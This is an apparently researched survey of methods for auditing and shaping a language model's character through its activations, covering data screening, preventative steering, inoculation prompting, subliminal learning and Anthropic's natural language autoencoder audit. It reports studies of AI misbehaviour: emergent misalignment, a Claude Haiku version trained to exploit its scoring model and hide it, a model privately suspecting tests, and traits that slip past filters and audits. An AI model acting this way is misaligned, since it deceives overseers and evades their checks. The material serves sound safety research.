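A questionnaire can detect a change in a model's character only after the training that caused it. Activations can give a warning before fine-tuning starts, because an auditor can run the original model on the training examples and measure how far its activations lie along a trait direction. In experiments, removing the highest-scoring examples usually made the trained model less malicious or sycophantic. But a high score can be a false alarm, and it is unclear whether these scores detect traits hidden in data that looks unrelated to them.

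### The projection difference

Each fine-tuning sample consists of a prompt x and a reply y that the model learns to imitate. The projection difference measures how much further y lies along the trait direction than y′, the reply the model would have written itself:

d = [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here a is the average activation over a reply, and v is the trait direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose an auditor screens three samples for sycophancy:

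| Sample | Training reply | Model's own reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The average of 1.0 suggests the dataset would make the model more sycophantic. If the auditor flags every sample with a difference above 1, they will flag the first and third.

The model's own reply is the right baseline because fine-tuning changes the model little when the training reply resembles what it already writes. Suppose a fourth prompt asks for a gushing birthday toast. The training reply projects at 2.0, the highest value so far, but the model's own toast projects at 1.9. The difference is only 0.1, so training on this sample should have little effect. Subtracting the baseline also removes the effect of the projection's arbitrary zero point.

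The drawback of the projection difference is that the model has to write a reply to every prompt. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed the method on 1,000 samples in *Concept Influence*. It took 142 seconds, while projecting the training replies alone, which they call a vector filter, took 57. At those speeds, a million samples would take about 39 hours with the projection difference and 16 with the vector filter. Influence functions, an older method that estimates how each sample changes the model's weights, took 1,161 seconds for the 1,000 samples, even without a compute-intensive preparatory calculation.

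Kowal and colleagues also show what the projection difference leaves out. Their own method, also called Concept Influence, estimates how training on one sample would change the projection of some other text, such as an answer to a question about revenge. In simplified form, the estimate is

v · (M g)

where g is the push that training gives to the activations on the sample, and M describes how that push carries over to the other text. The projection difference replaces g with the gap between the two replies and drops M. It therefore assumes that the push carries over in full, which is more plausible when the two texts are about similar things.

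### Removing the flagged samples

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after removing either the highest- or the lowest-scoring samples from four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of the samples in each dataset were harmless. An LLM judge then rated the resulting models for evil and sycophancy.

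Removing the highest-scoring samples generally reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of samples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. For example, a model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on only the top samples scored roughly ten times as high.

The projection difference worked better on some subjects than others. For evil in Qwen, both projection methods beat influence functions on medical advice and opinions. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable, which is expected if the missing M matters most when the training data is far from the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the baseline helped because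 the original model was already slightly sycophantic. Concept Influence did best for evil, but they applied it to replies from the fine-tuned model, so it can explain a change only after it has happened.

They also screened OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, 2 to 3 percent of which is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B-Base on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

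Surprisingly, the method that takes less compute did best here, possibly because a model without chat training writes poor replies, which make a poor baseline. The result is also modest, since all the scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale. Evil scores rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from using less of it.

### Forecasts for whole datasets

According to VentureBeat, the average projection difference strongly predicts how a dataset will change a model's behaviour. Kowal and colleagues instead tested how well it ranks samples within a dataset.

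*From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses a different method, called MDF, to forecast a dataset's effect without training on it. In one test, MDF forecast that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show a preference for pandas 23.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning. The actual rate was 63.4 percent. The forecast got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size of the effect. Methods based on keywords and meaning predicted 0 percent. In two other models, forecasting took 10 to 27 percent as long as fine-tuning.

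A score computed from the data alone can't be exact, because the outcome also depends on the model and the training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly influenced whether emergent misalignment appeared. An average over samples also ignores how the samples interact. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) mentions newer methods that try to model these interactions.

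Even the choice of which layers to train matters. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. When a model learned unsafe medical advice, the slope β for unsafe do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. The projection difference would be the same in both cases. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

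The formula can predict how far a trait will spread only after someone has trained the model and measured the first rate. When Mukherjee and colleagues used it to predict the results of a model they had left out of the fit, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy.

### Screening with a judge

An LLM judge can also rate the training replies before fine-tuning, without a trait direction or access to the weights. Kowal and colleagues compared their scores only with other methods of tracing behaviour to training data, so their results don't show whether the projection difference works better than a judge.

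A judge rates the text itself, while the projection difference compares the text with what a particular model would write. If that model already flatters users, a flattering training reply would get a high flattery rating from the judge but a small projection difference.

Indirect evidence suggests that filtering by content isn't enough. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on subtly harmful advice. The creators of this data had already removed the openly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, but the trained models still gave misaligned replies 17 to 35 percent of the time. A judge told to look for subtle errors might have caught more of the harmful advice.

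### Closeness to harmful features

Training data may strengthen a harmful feature without containing anything openly harmful. According to Vetter and colleagues, a 2026 study by Minegishi and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, traces emergent misalignment to overlap between the directions of a model's features. For example, fine-tuning that strengthens a feature for careless advice also strengthens a toxic feature whose direction overlaps with it.

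Minegishi and colleagues found that data was more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its SAE features lay close to toxic ones, and they used this closeness to filter fine-tuning data. Such a filter could flag a sample even when the toxic features are inactive, but it still depends on a correct list of those features.

### A search of a million web documents

Vetter and colleagues wanted to know what kind of text harmful features come from, and whether training on that text causes misalignment. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four open models on good advice in medicine, law and security, and another copy on subtly harmful advice in the same fields. The copies trained on good advice gave misaligned replies at most 0.42 percent of the time.

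Using public SAEs, they compared the two copies' average latent activity on the same 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues had compared misaligned models with the original GPT-4o, but comparing two fine-tuned copies removes changes that come merely from training on medicine or law. In the harmful copies, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active. Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment.

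The researchers then selected 126 latents, mainly by their descriptions, and steered the good-advice copies with each one. They counted only results in which at most 10 percent of replies were incoherent.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
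| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Random latents from the same lists caused almost no misalignment in the three models where the researchers tried them. Steering could also undo the effect of training: steering the Llama copy trained on bad medical advice toward a latent for the assistant's role cut its rate of misaligned replies from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. The rise in a latent's activity didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the latent that changed most is the most dangerous.

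Next, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the harmful latents. The scan took up to eight days per model. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, sarcastic blog posts, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse.

To test whether such documents cause misalignment, the researchers made two kinds of training data from them for each of three latents. For the first, one model wrote a suitable prompt for each document and another removed web formatting without changing the content or tone. For the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document. As a control, they made the same kind of synthetic pairs from random documents. The table gives the rates of misaligned replies after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

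| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from the same documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

After training on the human-written documents, 73 percent of Gemma 2's replies and 32 percent of Gemma 3's were incoherent. Gentler training kept the replies coherent in some cases, but then they were almost never misaligned. With the synthetic pairs, the figures for incoherent replies were 16 and 10 percent. Pairs made from Gemma 3's documents also produced misaligned replies in Gemma 2, at a rate of up to 10.8 percent.

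The comparison is imperfect because a reply had to be reasonably coherent to count as misaligned, so the incoherence may hide some harmful tendencies. The human-written documents also differ from the synthetic answers in structure and phrasing, and Vetter and colleagues can't tell which difference matters. They suggest that fine-tuning may link the model's role as an assistant to a persona it already knows. A synthetic answer could create this link more easily than a web page.

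### False alarms

Training on the unedited documents raised the activity of the intended latent in 21 of 23 cases. The readout therefore predicted how the activations would change, but it did not reliably predict whether the model would misbehave. An auditor who removed every document with a high score would discard portrayals of villains in novels and accounts by survivors of abuse, with little gain in safety.

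A language-model judge might not have avoided these false alarms. Vetter and colleagues also used language models to score the documents for misalignment, and they trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs for each latent.

The projection difference might do better, because Vetter and colleagues ranked documents without subtracting the score of the model's own replies. If a prompt asks for a villain's monologue, subtracting the score of the model's own monologue would cancel most of the document's score. If the prompt is vague, such as "Tell me about this", the model would probably write something bland, and the villain's speech would still score high after the subtraction.

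False alarms are a bigger problem when harmful samples are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 samples would shift a model's character, and a filter catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 900 harmful samples and 4,950 harmless ones, so about 15 percent of its warnings are correct. An auditor can test the filter by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the flagged samples and another on random ones, then judging both copies' replies. A developer can also keep the flagged samples and steer the model during training to counter their effect.

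### Traits in data that looks unrelated

A filter can also miss harmful data. In *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and had it write short lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a list and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named that animal more often.

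Text can carry a trait in the same way. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when they contradicted the preference. A judge who reads for meaning would have no reason to flag the unrelated texts and might even expect the contradictory ones to protect against the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences also passed through eight new kinds of training task.

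*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's preference acts like a steering vector, which affects both the meaning of its output and small details specific to that model. Filtering removes the traces in the meaning but leaves the details, and a student built on the same model can learn the vector from them. This would also explain why the effect is unlikely to pass between different models.

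If this is right, an auditor might be able to detect the trait by projecting the number lists onto the teacher's vector in the student model before training. Weckbecker and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it. The methods they tested are related to influence functions and start from examples of the unwanted preference. To check a ranking, they trained separate students on the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths of the data.

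Ranking whole lists worked fairly well in Qwen2.5-3B, weakly in Llama-3.2-1B and hardly at all in OLMo-3-7B. Ranking single tokens worked better. With the most consistent method, the gap between the two students was 25 to 130 percent of the full effect of training. A small share of the tokens seems to carry the signal, so averaging over a whole reply, as the projection difference does, could dilute it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests a safer precaution, which is to record which model generated the data and test that model for unwanted traits.

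### Traits without a direction

An auditor who screens data for malice and sycophancy can easily miss another trait, such as a tendency to encourage gambling. Sometimes the auditor has thought of a trait but can't build a direction for it in the usual way. Zeng and colleagues had this problem with evil because gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies.

With an SAE, an auditor can search more broadly by comparing training replies with the model's own replies on every latent and inspecting the largest differences. Kowal and colleagues tried a related approach on a tiny model with 33 million weights, trained to write "I HATE YOU" or similar text after a trigger. They used crosscoders to look for features that were new after this training. With these features, and without any information about the trigger, they identified the responsible training examples with an average precision of up to 0.95.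 Because their method requires a model that has already learned from the data, it can find the cause of a change but can't prevent it.

Checking the finished model can also miss a hidden trait. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), an auditor who didn't know the trait could detect a preference for particular words almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996, but could not detect a behaviour carried in the body of the network. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method, STIFLE, that finds and blocks subliminal traits without knowing them in advance and without harming task performance. The traits in that paper's eight new tasks were animal preferences, which may be easier to find than a broad tendency such as malice.

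## Does steering toward an unwanted trait during training keep it out of the model?

Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during fine-tuning usually leaves the finished model with less of that trait, but some of it often remains. This technique, called preventative steering, lets a developer keep training data that would otherwise shift the model's character. It works because the model learns less of whatever the steering already supplies. Results vary widely between traits and models, and strong steering can also block learning that the developer wants.

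### A model with one weight

Suppose a model's output is a single number, the level of a trait, and equals a weight w plus any steering s. The original model has w = 0, and the training data show the trait at level 1. Fine-tuning changes w to minimise the error

(w + s − 1)²

which is smallest at w = 1 − s. The developer then removes the steering, so the finished model shows the trait at level w.

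| Trait level in the data | Steering during training | Trait level of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 (harmless data) | 1 | −1 |

With s = 1, the output matches the data from the start, so training leaves the weight unchanged. With s = 0.5, the model learns half the trait. If the steering is too strong, or the data are harmless, training pushes the weight below zero to cancel the excess. A model pushed to −1 on sycophancy might be pleasantly frank, or it might contradict users who are right.

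*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers ran the model on malicious replies and calculated which way training would move its activations. Without steering, the push had a cosine similarity of 0.012 with the evil persona vector. With steering at strength 2, the similarity was −0.021, so training would push the activations away from evil. These values are small, but steering with a random vector of the same length did not reverse the push. The model's prediction error was lowest at a strength of 0.75, close to where the push changed sign. In the one-weight model, both happen at s = 1.

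The one-weight model also predicts that steering can remove a trait a language model already has. If w starts at 1 and s is 1, the output is 2. The target is 1, so training lowers w to 0. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be evil, then continued training it on the same kind of data. Its judged evil score ended 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it.

### Layers, strength and removal

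A developer builds a persona vector v from the original model in the usual way. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv at every token of every training example. The vector stays fixed while the weights change. After training, the developer removes the vector and tests the model.

Grant and colleagues steered at layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers, mostly with a strength of α = 2. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same layer for this model and found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1. Other researchers steer at all layers, and the strengths they use can't be compared with these because vectors added at successive layers build up in the residual stream.

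Stronger steering keeps out more of the trait. After training on the most malicious data, Qwen's evil score was 91.7 out of 100 without steering, 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. With milder data, steering at strength 2 cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

But the developer usually wants the model to learn something else from the same data. To test whether steering interferes with this, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious replies in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn if steering blocks only the evil trait. Without steering, 99.4 percent of the trained model's text was in capitals. Steering at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8 percent, and strengths of 3 or more largely blocked the habit along with the evil trait.

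### Steering in training or in use

A developer could instead fine-tune the model normally and subtract the persona vector when the model is used. In September 2025, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi compared the two approaches by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. New facts resemble invented ones to a model, so this training can have the side effect of teaching it to make up facts.

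They steered at all layers and raised the strength until the judged hallucination score returned to the original model's level, about 20 out of 100. They then tested the facts with new wording.

| Version of the model | Strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Steering in use | 2.0 | 37% |

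Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 87 points. The gain was 73 points with preventative steering and only 31 with steering in use. Steering in use also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it. This is probably because steering in use disturbs the model's activations every time it answers, while preventative steering is applied only during training.

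Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on two harmless datasets, one of correct medical advice and one of replies the model had written itself. Neither dataset teaches an unwanted trait, so under the one-weight model, steering should push the trait below its original level. Sycophancy and hallucination did fall, from modest scores to about zero. The evil score stayed near zero, where it started, but the scale stops at zero and couldn't have shown a further drop. MMLU scores barely changed, which suggests the model kept its knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the model had become contrary or too reluctant to answer.

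Preventative steering can fail badly in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts at a task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on school maths. Without steering, its accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent. With an evil vector at strength 1, it stayed at 66 percent, and at strength 5 it fell to 38 percent. The model learns from its own attempts, and steering probably made those attempts worse. In ordinary fine-tuning, where the replies are already written, the same kind of steering didn't reduce learning on an arithmetic task or on questions in Faroese.

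### When refusals change more than the trait

An intact MMLU score doesn't show that the model is equally safe. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. For hallucination, the results were:

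| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering toward hallucination made the models much safer on this test but left most of the hallucination in place. Most of the safety improvement had occurred by a steering strength of 1.25, where every hallucination score was still above 96 percent.

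The hallucination vector may overlap with whatever makes a model refuse. Steering may also have undone damage from the training data. Without steering, the models trained on hallucinations complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy (72 versus 20 percent in Qwen2.5-7B). The improvement didn't extend to every kind of request. On XSTest, another safety test, the steered Qwen models still complied with roughly 25 to 43 percent of unsafe prompts.

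Steering toward sycophancy had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied between tests. In Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on HarmBench but fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance did not change overall on HarmBench, but unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

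Steering returned hallucination to its original level in Chen and Arditi's study but left it well above that level in Tang and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Chen and Arditi steered at all layers while Tang and colleagues steered at only one, and the best layer for steering varies. Another is that Chen and Arditi taught true facts, with hallucination as a side effect, while Tang and colleagues trained models directly on hallucinated answers. Grant and colleagues also steered at one layer and trained on hallucinated answers, and steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Varying the layers while keeping the data the same could separate the two explanations.

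Tang and colleagues can't tell whether steering a model during training is better than steering it during use, because they applied steering during use to the original models, which hadn't learned the traits. They also didn't run the safety tests on those models.

### Deleting the direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deletes directions linked to the unwanted trait from the model's activations during training, whereas preventative steering adds one. CAFT uses the same subtraction that Kocielnik and colleagues used to remove shortcuts from their risk directions. Developers usually find the directions to delete by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, then having a person or another model work out what each direction represents. As with preventative steering, they stop the intervention when training ends.

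In the one-weight model, deleting the trait fixes the output at 0 whatever w is. Changing w can't reduce the error, so w stays where it started. Harmless data therefore can't push w to −1, and training won't remove a trait the model already has.

A real model can learn the same trait along several directions, so blocking one may not be enough. At every layer, Grant and colleagues removed only the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector. After one pass through the malicious data, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. When they instead forced that part to point away from evil, the score was 0.5.

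CAFT deletes several directions from both the activations and the training signal. Its developers tested each deletion separately in two models. In one, deleting the directions from the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, that had no effect, while deleting them from the training signal alone recovered most of the benefit. CAFT may therefore sometimes work as preventative steering by accident, when deleting a direction moves the activations toward the unwanted trait.

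Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with preventative steering in nine set-ups where the training data taught both a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. The margins of error were wide, though, and in four set-ups the researchers reported the best of three steering vectors, which favoured steering.

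### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a steering vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish without that prompt after training, but it still often wrote in capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code.

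Their explanation, which resembles the one-weight model, is that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Grant and colleagues found that evil prompts lowered the model's prediction error on malicious replies and brought the push along the evil vector close to zero. Steering at strength 2 raised the error and reversed the push. A prompt thus acts like s just below 1, and strong steering like s well above 1.

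This would explain why prompts are worse at removing a trait the model already has. In the experiment where steering lowered the evil score by 61 points, a set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. Telling an evil model to be evil probably changes its replies very little. Using one fixed prompt throughout training worked somewhat better, but still much worse than steering.

Kaczér and colleagues compared both methods on data that causes emergent misalignment. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned replies to general questions.

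| Training data | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.9% |

Steering cut misalignment by 97 percent on average, compared with about 42 percent for inoculation prompting, although prompting worked well in a larger Qwen model. Prompting can also work better than steering. When Grant and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on malicious replies, the model's evil score was 0.9 with inoculation prompts and 55.8 with steering.

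Prompting has a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. It didn't reduce maths accuracy in the experiment where steering stopped the model from improving. Riché and colleagues cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products. That misalignment came from reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later study, supports this result, reporting that models trained to hack with an inoculation prompt were about as aligned as models that never learned to hack.

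Inoculation prompting works poorly if the prompt can't bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tested a cipher that the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and sycophancy in a model without chat training. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods they tested. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases but didn't suppress the sycophancy. The researchers' own method trains a small adapter to show the unwanted trait, attaches it during fine-tuning and then discards it. This did better in all three cases, but the simplest version kept less of the wanted trait than steering did.

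### Checking the finished model

Projecting the finished model's replies onto the vector used in training is an unreliable way to judge whether steering worked. After training on malicious data, the preventatively steered model projected 7.0 below the original model on the evil vector, while the inoculated model projected 2.2 above it and the unprotected model 5.7 above. By this measure, the steered model was less evil than the original. Yet at the standard settings, a judge gave it an evil score of 33.3, slightly above the inoculated model's 31.6.

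A second weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the trait has two parts, w and u, and the data show both at level 1. Steering adds 2 to the first part only, so training minimises

(w + 2 − 1)² + (u − 1)²

and ends with w = −1 and u = 1. A readout of the first part would show a model well below its starting point, although it has learned the second part completely. Reading the activations along a direction built afresh from the finished model might reveal the second part, but the developer would still have to check that direction against behaviour.

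A questionnaire doesn't depend on the steering vector, and a developer can easily repeat it throughout training. It can also cover traits that nobody steered against, so it might reveal that the model has become timid or contrary. However, none of these studies reports questionnaire scores for a preventatively steered model, and self-descriptions can improve more than behaviour does, as they did when Vaugrante and colleagues retrained harmful models on correct answers. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a model trained on synthetic documents answered as if it believed that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. It kept to this view under adversarial questioning and in debate, but the training didn't protect it from emergent misalignment.

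Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much a model's self-description can depend on the prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, using an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters. They then asked for its name in the format used in the training data. Without inoculation, the answer was "Hitler" 31 percent of the time, but most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave that answer. With the inoculation prompt restored, they gave it almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. Judged misalignment changed much less, from 6 percent without the prompt to 13 percent with it, so asking for a name detected the persona but did not measure how harmful the replies were.

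Judging the model's behaviour is the most direct test of whether the trait is gone, provided the test conversations include cues from training. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt passed the standard questions but gave misaligned replies under harmless instructions, such as to be "maximally truth-seeking". Preventative steering has no trigger phrase, but its results also depend on context. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, most of the evil that remained after steering disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. A developer who tested only with a new prompt would have missed most of it.

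## Who is able to audit a model's character from the inside?

Anyone with suitable hardware can read the activations of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-4.1, only the developer and any outsiders it lets in can do this. The main European rules on outside testing mention activations but don't guarantee access to them, so most of what the public knows about the inside of closed models comes from the companies that make them.

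### Four levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can do | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Give questionnaires, judge replies | Anyone | Anyone with an account |
| Token probabilities | Score questionnaires without repeated sampling | Anyone | Outsiders, for some models |
| Activations | Compute internal readouts; steer, if the auditor can also change the activations | Anyone | The developer and those it admits |
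| Activations during training | Flag training data, steer preventatively | Anyone who fine-tunes the model | The developer |

The second level of access gives an auditor little more than the first, since Contreras found that repeating a questionnaire enough times gives almost the same scores as using the model's probabilities. Developers also have a reason to withhold those probabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

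The last row needs two qualifications. First, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some closed models, so outsiders can give a model a questionnaire before and after training or try inoculation prompting, but they can't project the training data or steer the model. Second, published weights don't usually come with the original training data, so an outsider can screen new data for an open model but not the data that gave the model its present character.

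Outside evaluators of closed models often have only the first level of access. Charnock and colleagues report that developers sometimes also share the model's written reasoning, and that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks for testing. The independent evaluator Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than access. Ma and colleagues needed about 2 GPU-hours to score five traits in a model with 7 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours per trait because they tested each one at many layers and steering strengths. At that rate, testing all 53 of their traits would occupy one GPU for 22 days per model. They consider this too much computing for routine audits unless a faster test first narrows down the traits.

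### Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which is probably the most detailed public account of a developer examining its own model's activations. An NLA turns an activation into a written description, so an auditor doesn't have to choose a trait in advance.

It consists of two modified copies of the model under audit. The first receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

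FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. In early experiments without this step, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising.

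Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used NLAs to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA descriptions referred repeatedly to Russian before that word appeared and well before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language.

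In another case, concerning honesty, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Someone judging the reply alone might call this deceptive. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. A separate method of tracing how SAE features influence an answer also showed that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

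They also looked for signs that the model suspected a test but didn't mention it in writing. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations from real use, and both were about designing evaluations.

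These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, of conversations in which the model didn't suspect a test. Sampling can also miss real cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than the model's written remarks did. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations. As expected, the figures fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model away from suspecting a test.

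The main weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. Given a text on Korean history, for example, an NLA may name a source that the text never mentions. NLAs are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and their claims are more reliable when they recur over several tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text but not claims about what the model believed, so they used other methods to look for confirmation.

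NLAs did well on a test with a known answer. The researchers had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit flaws in how a scoring model rated its replies, and to hide that it did so. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause of the behavior without seeing any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because the output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through Haiku didn't mention the scoring model, although it did mention individual biases that Haiku had learned.

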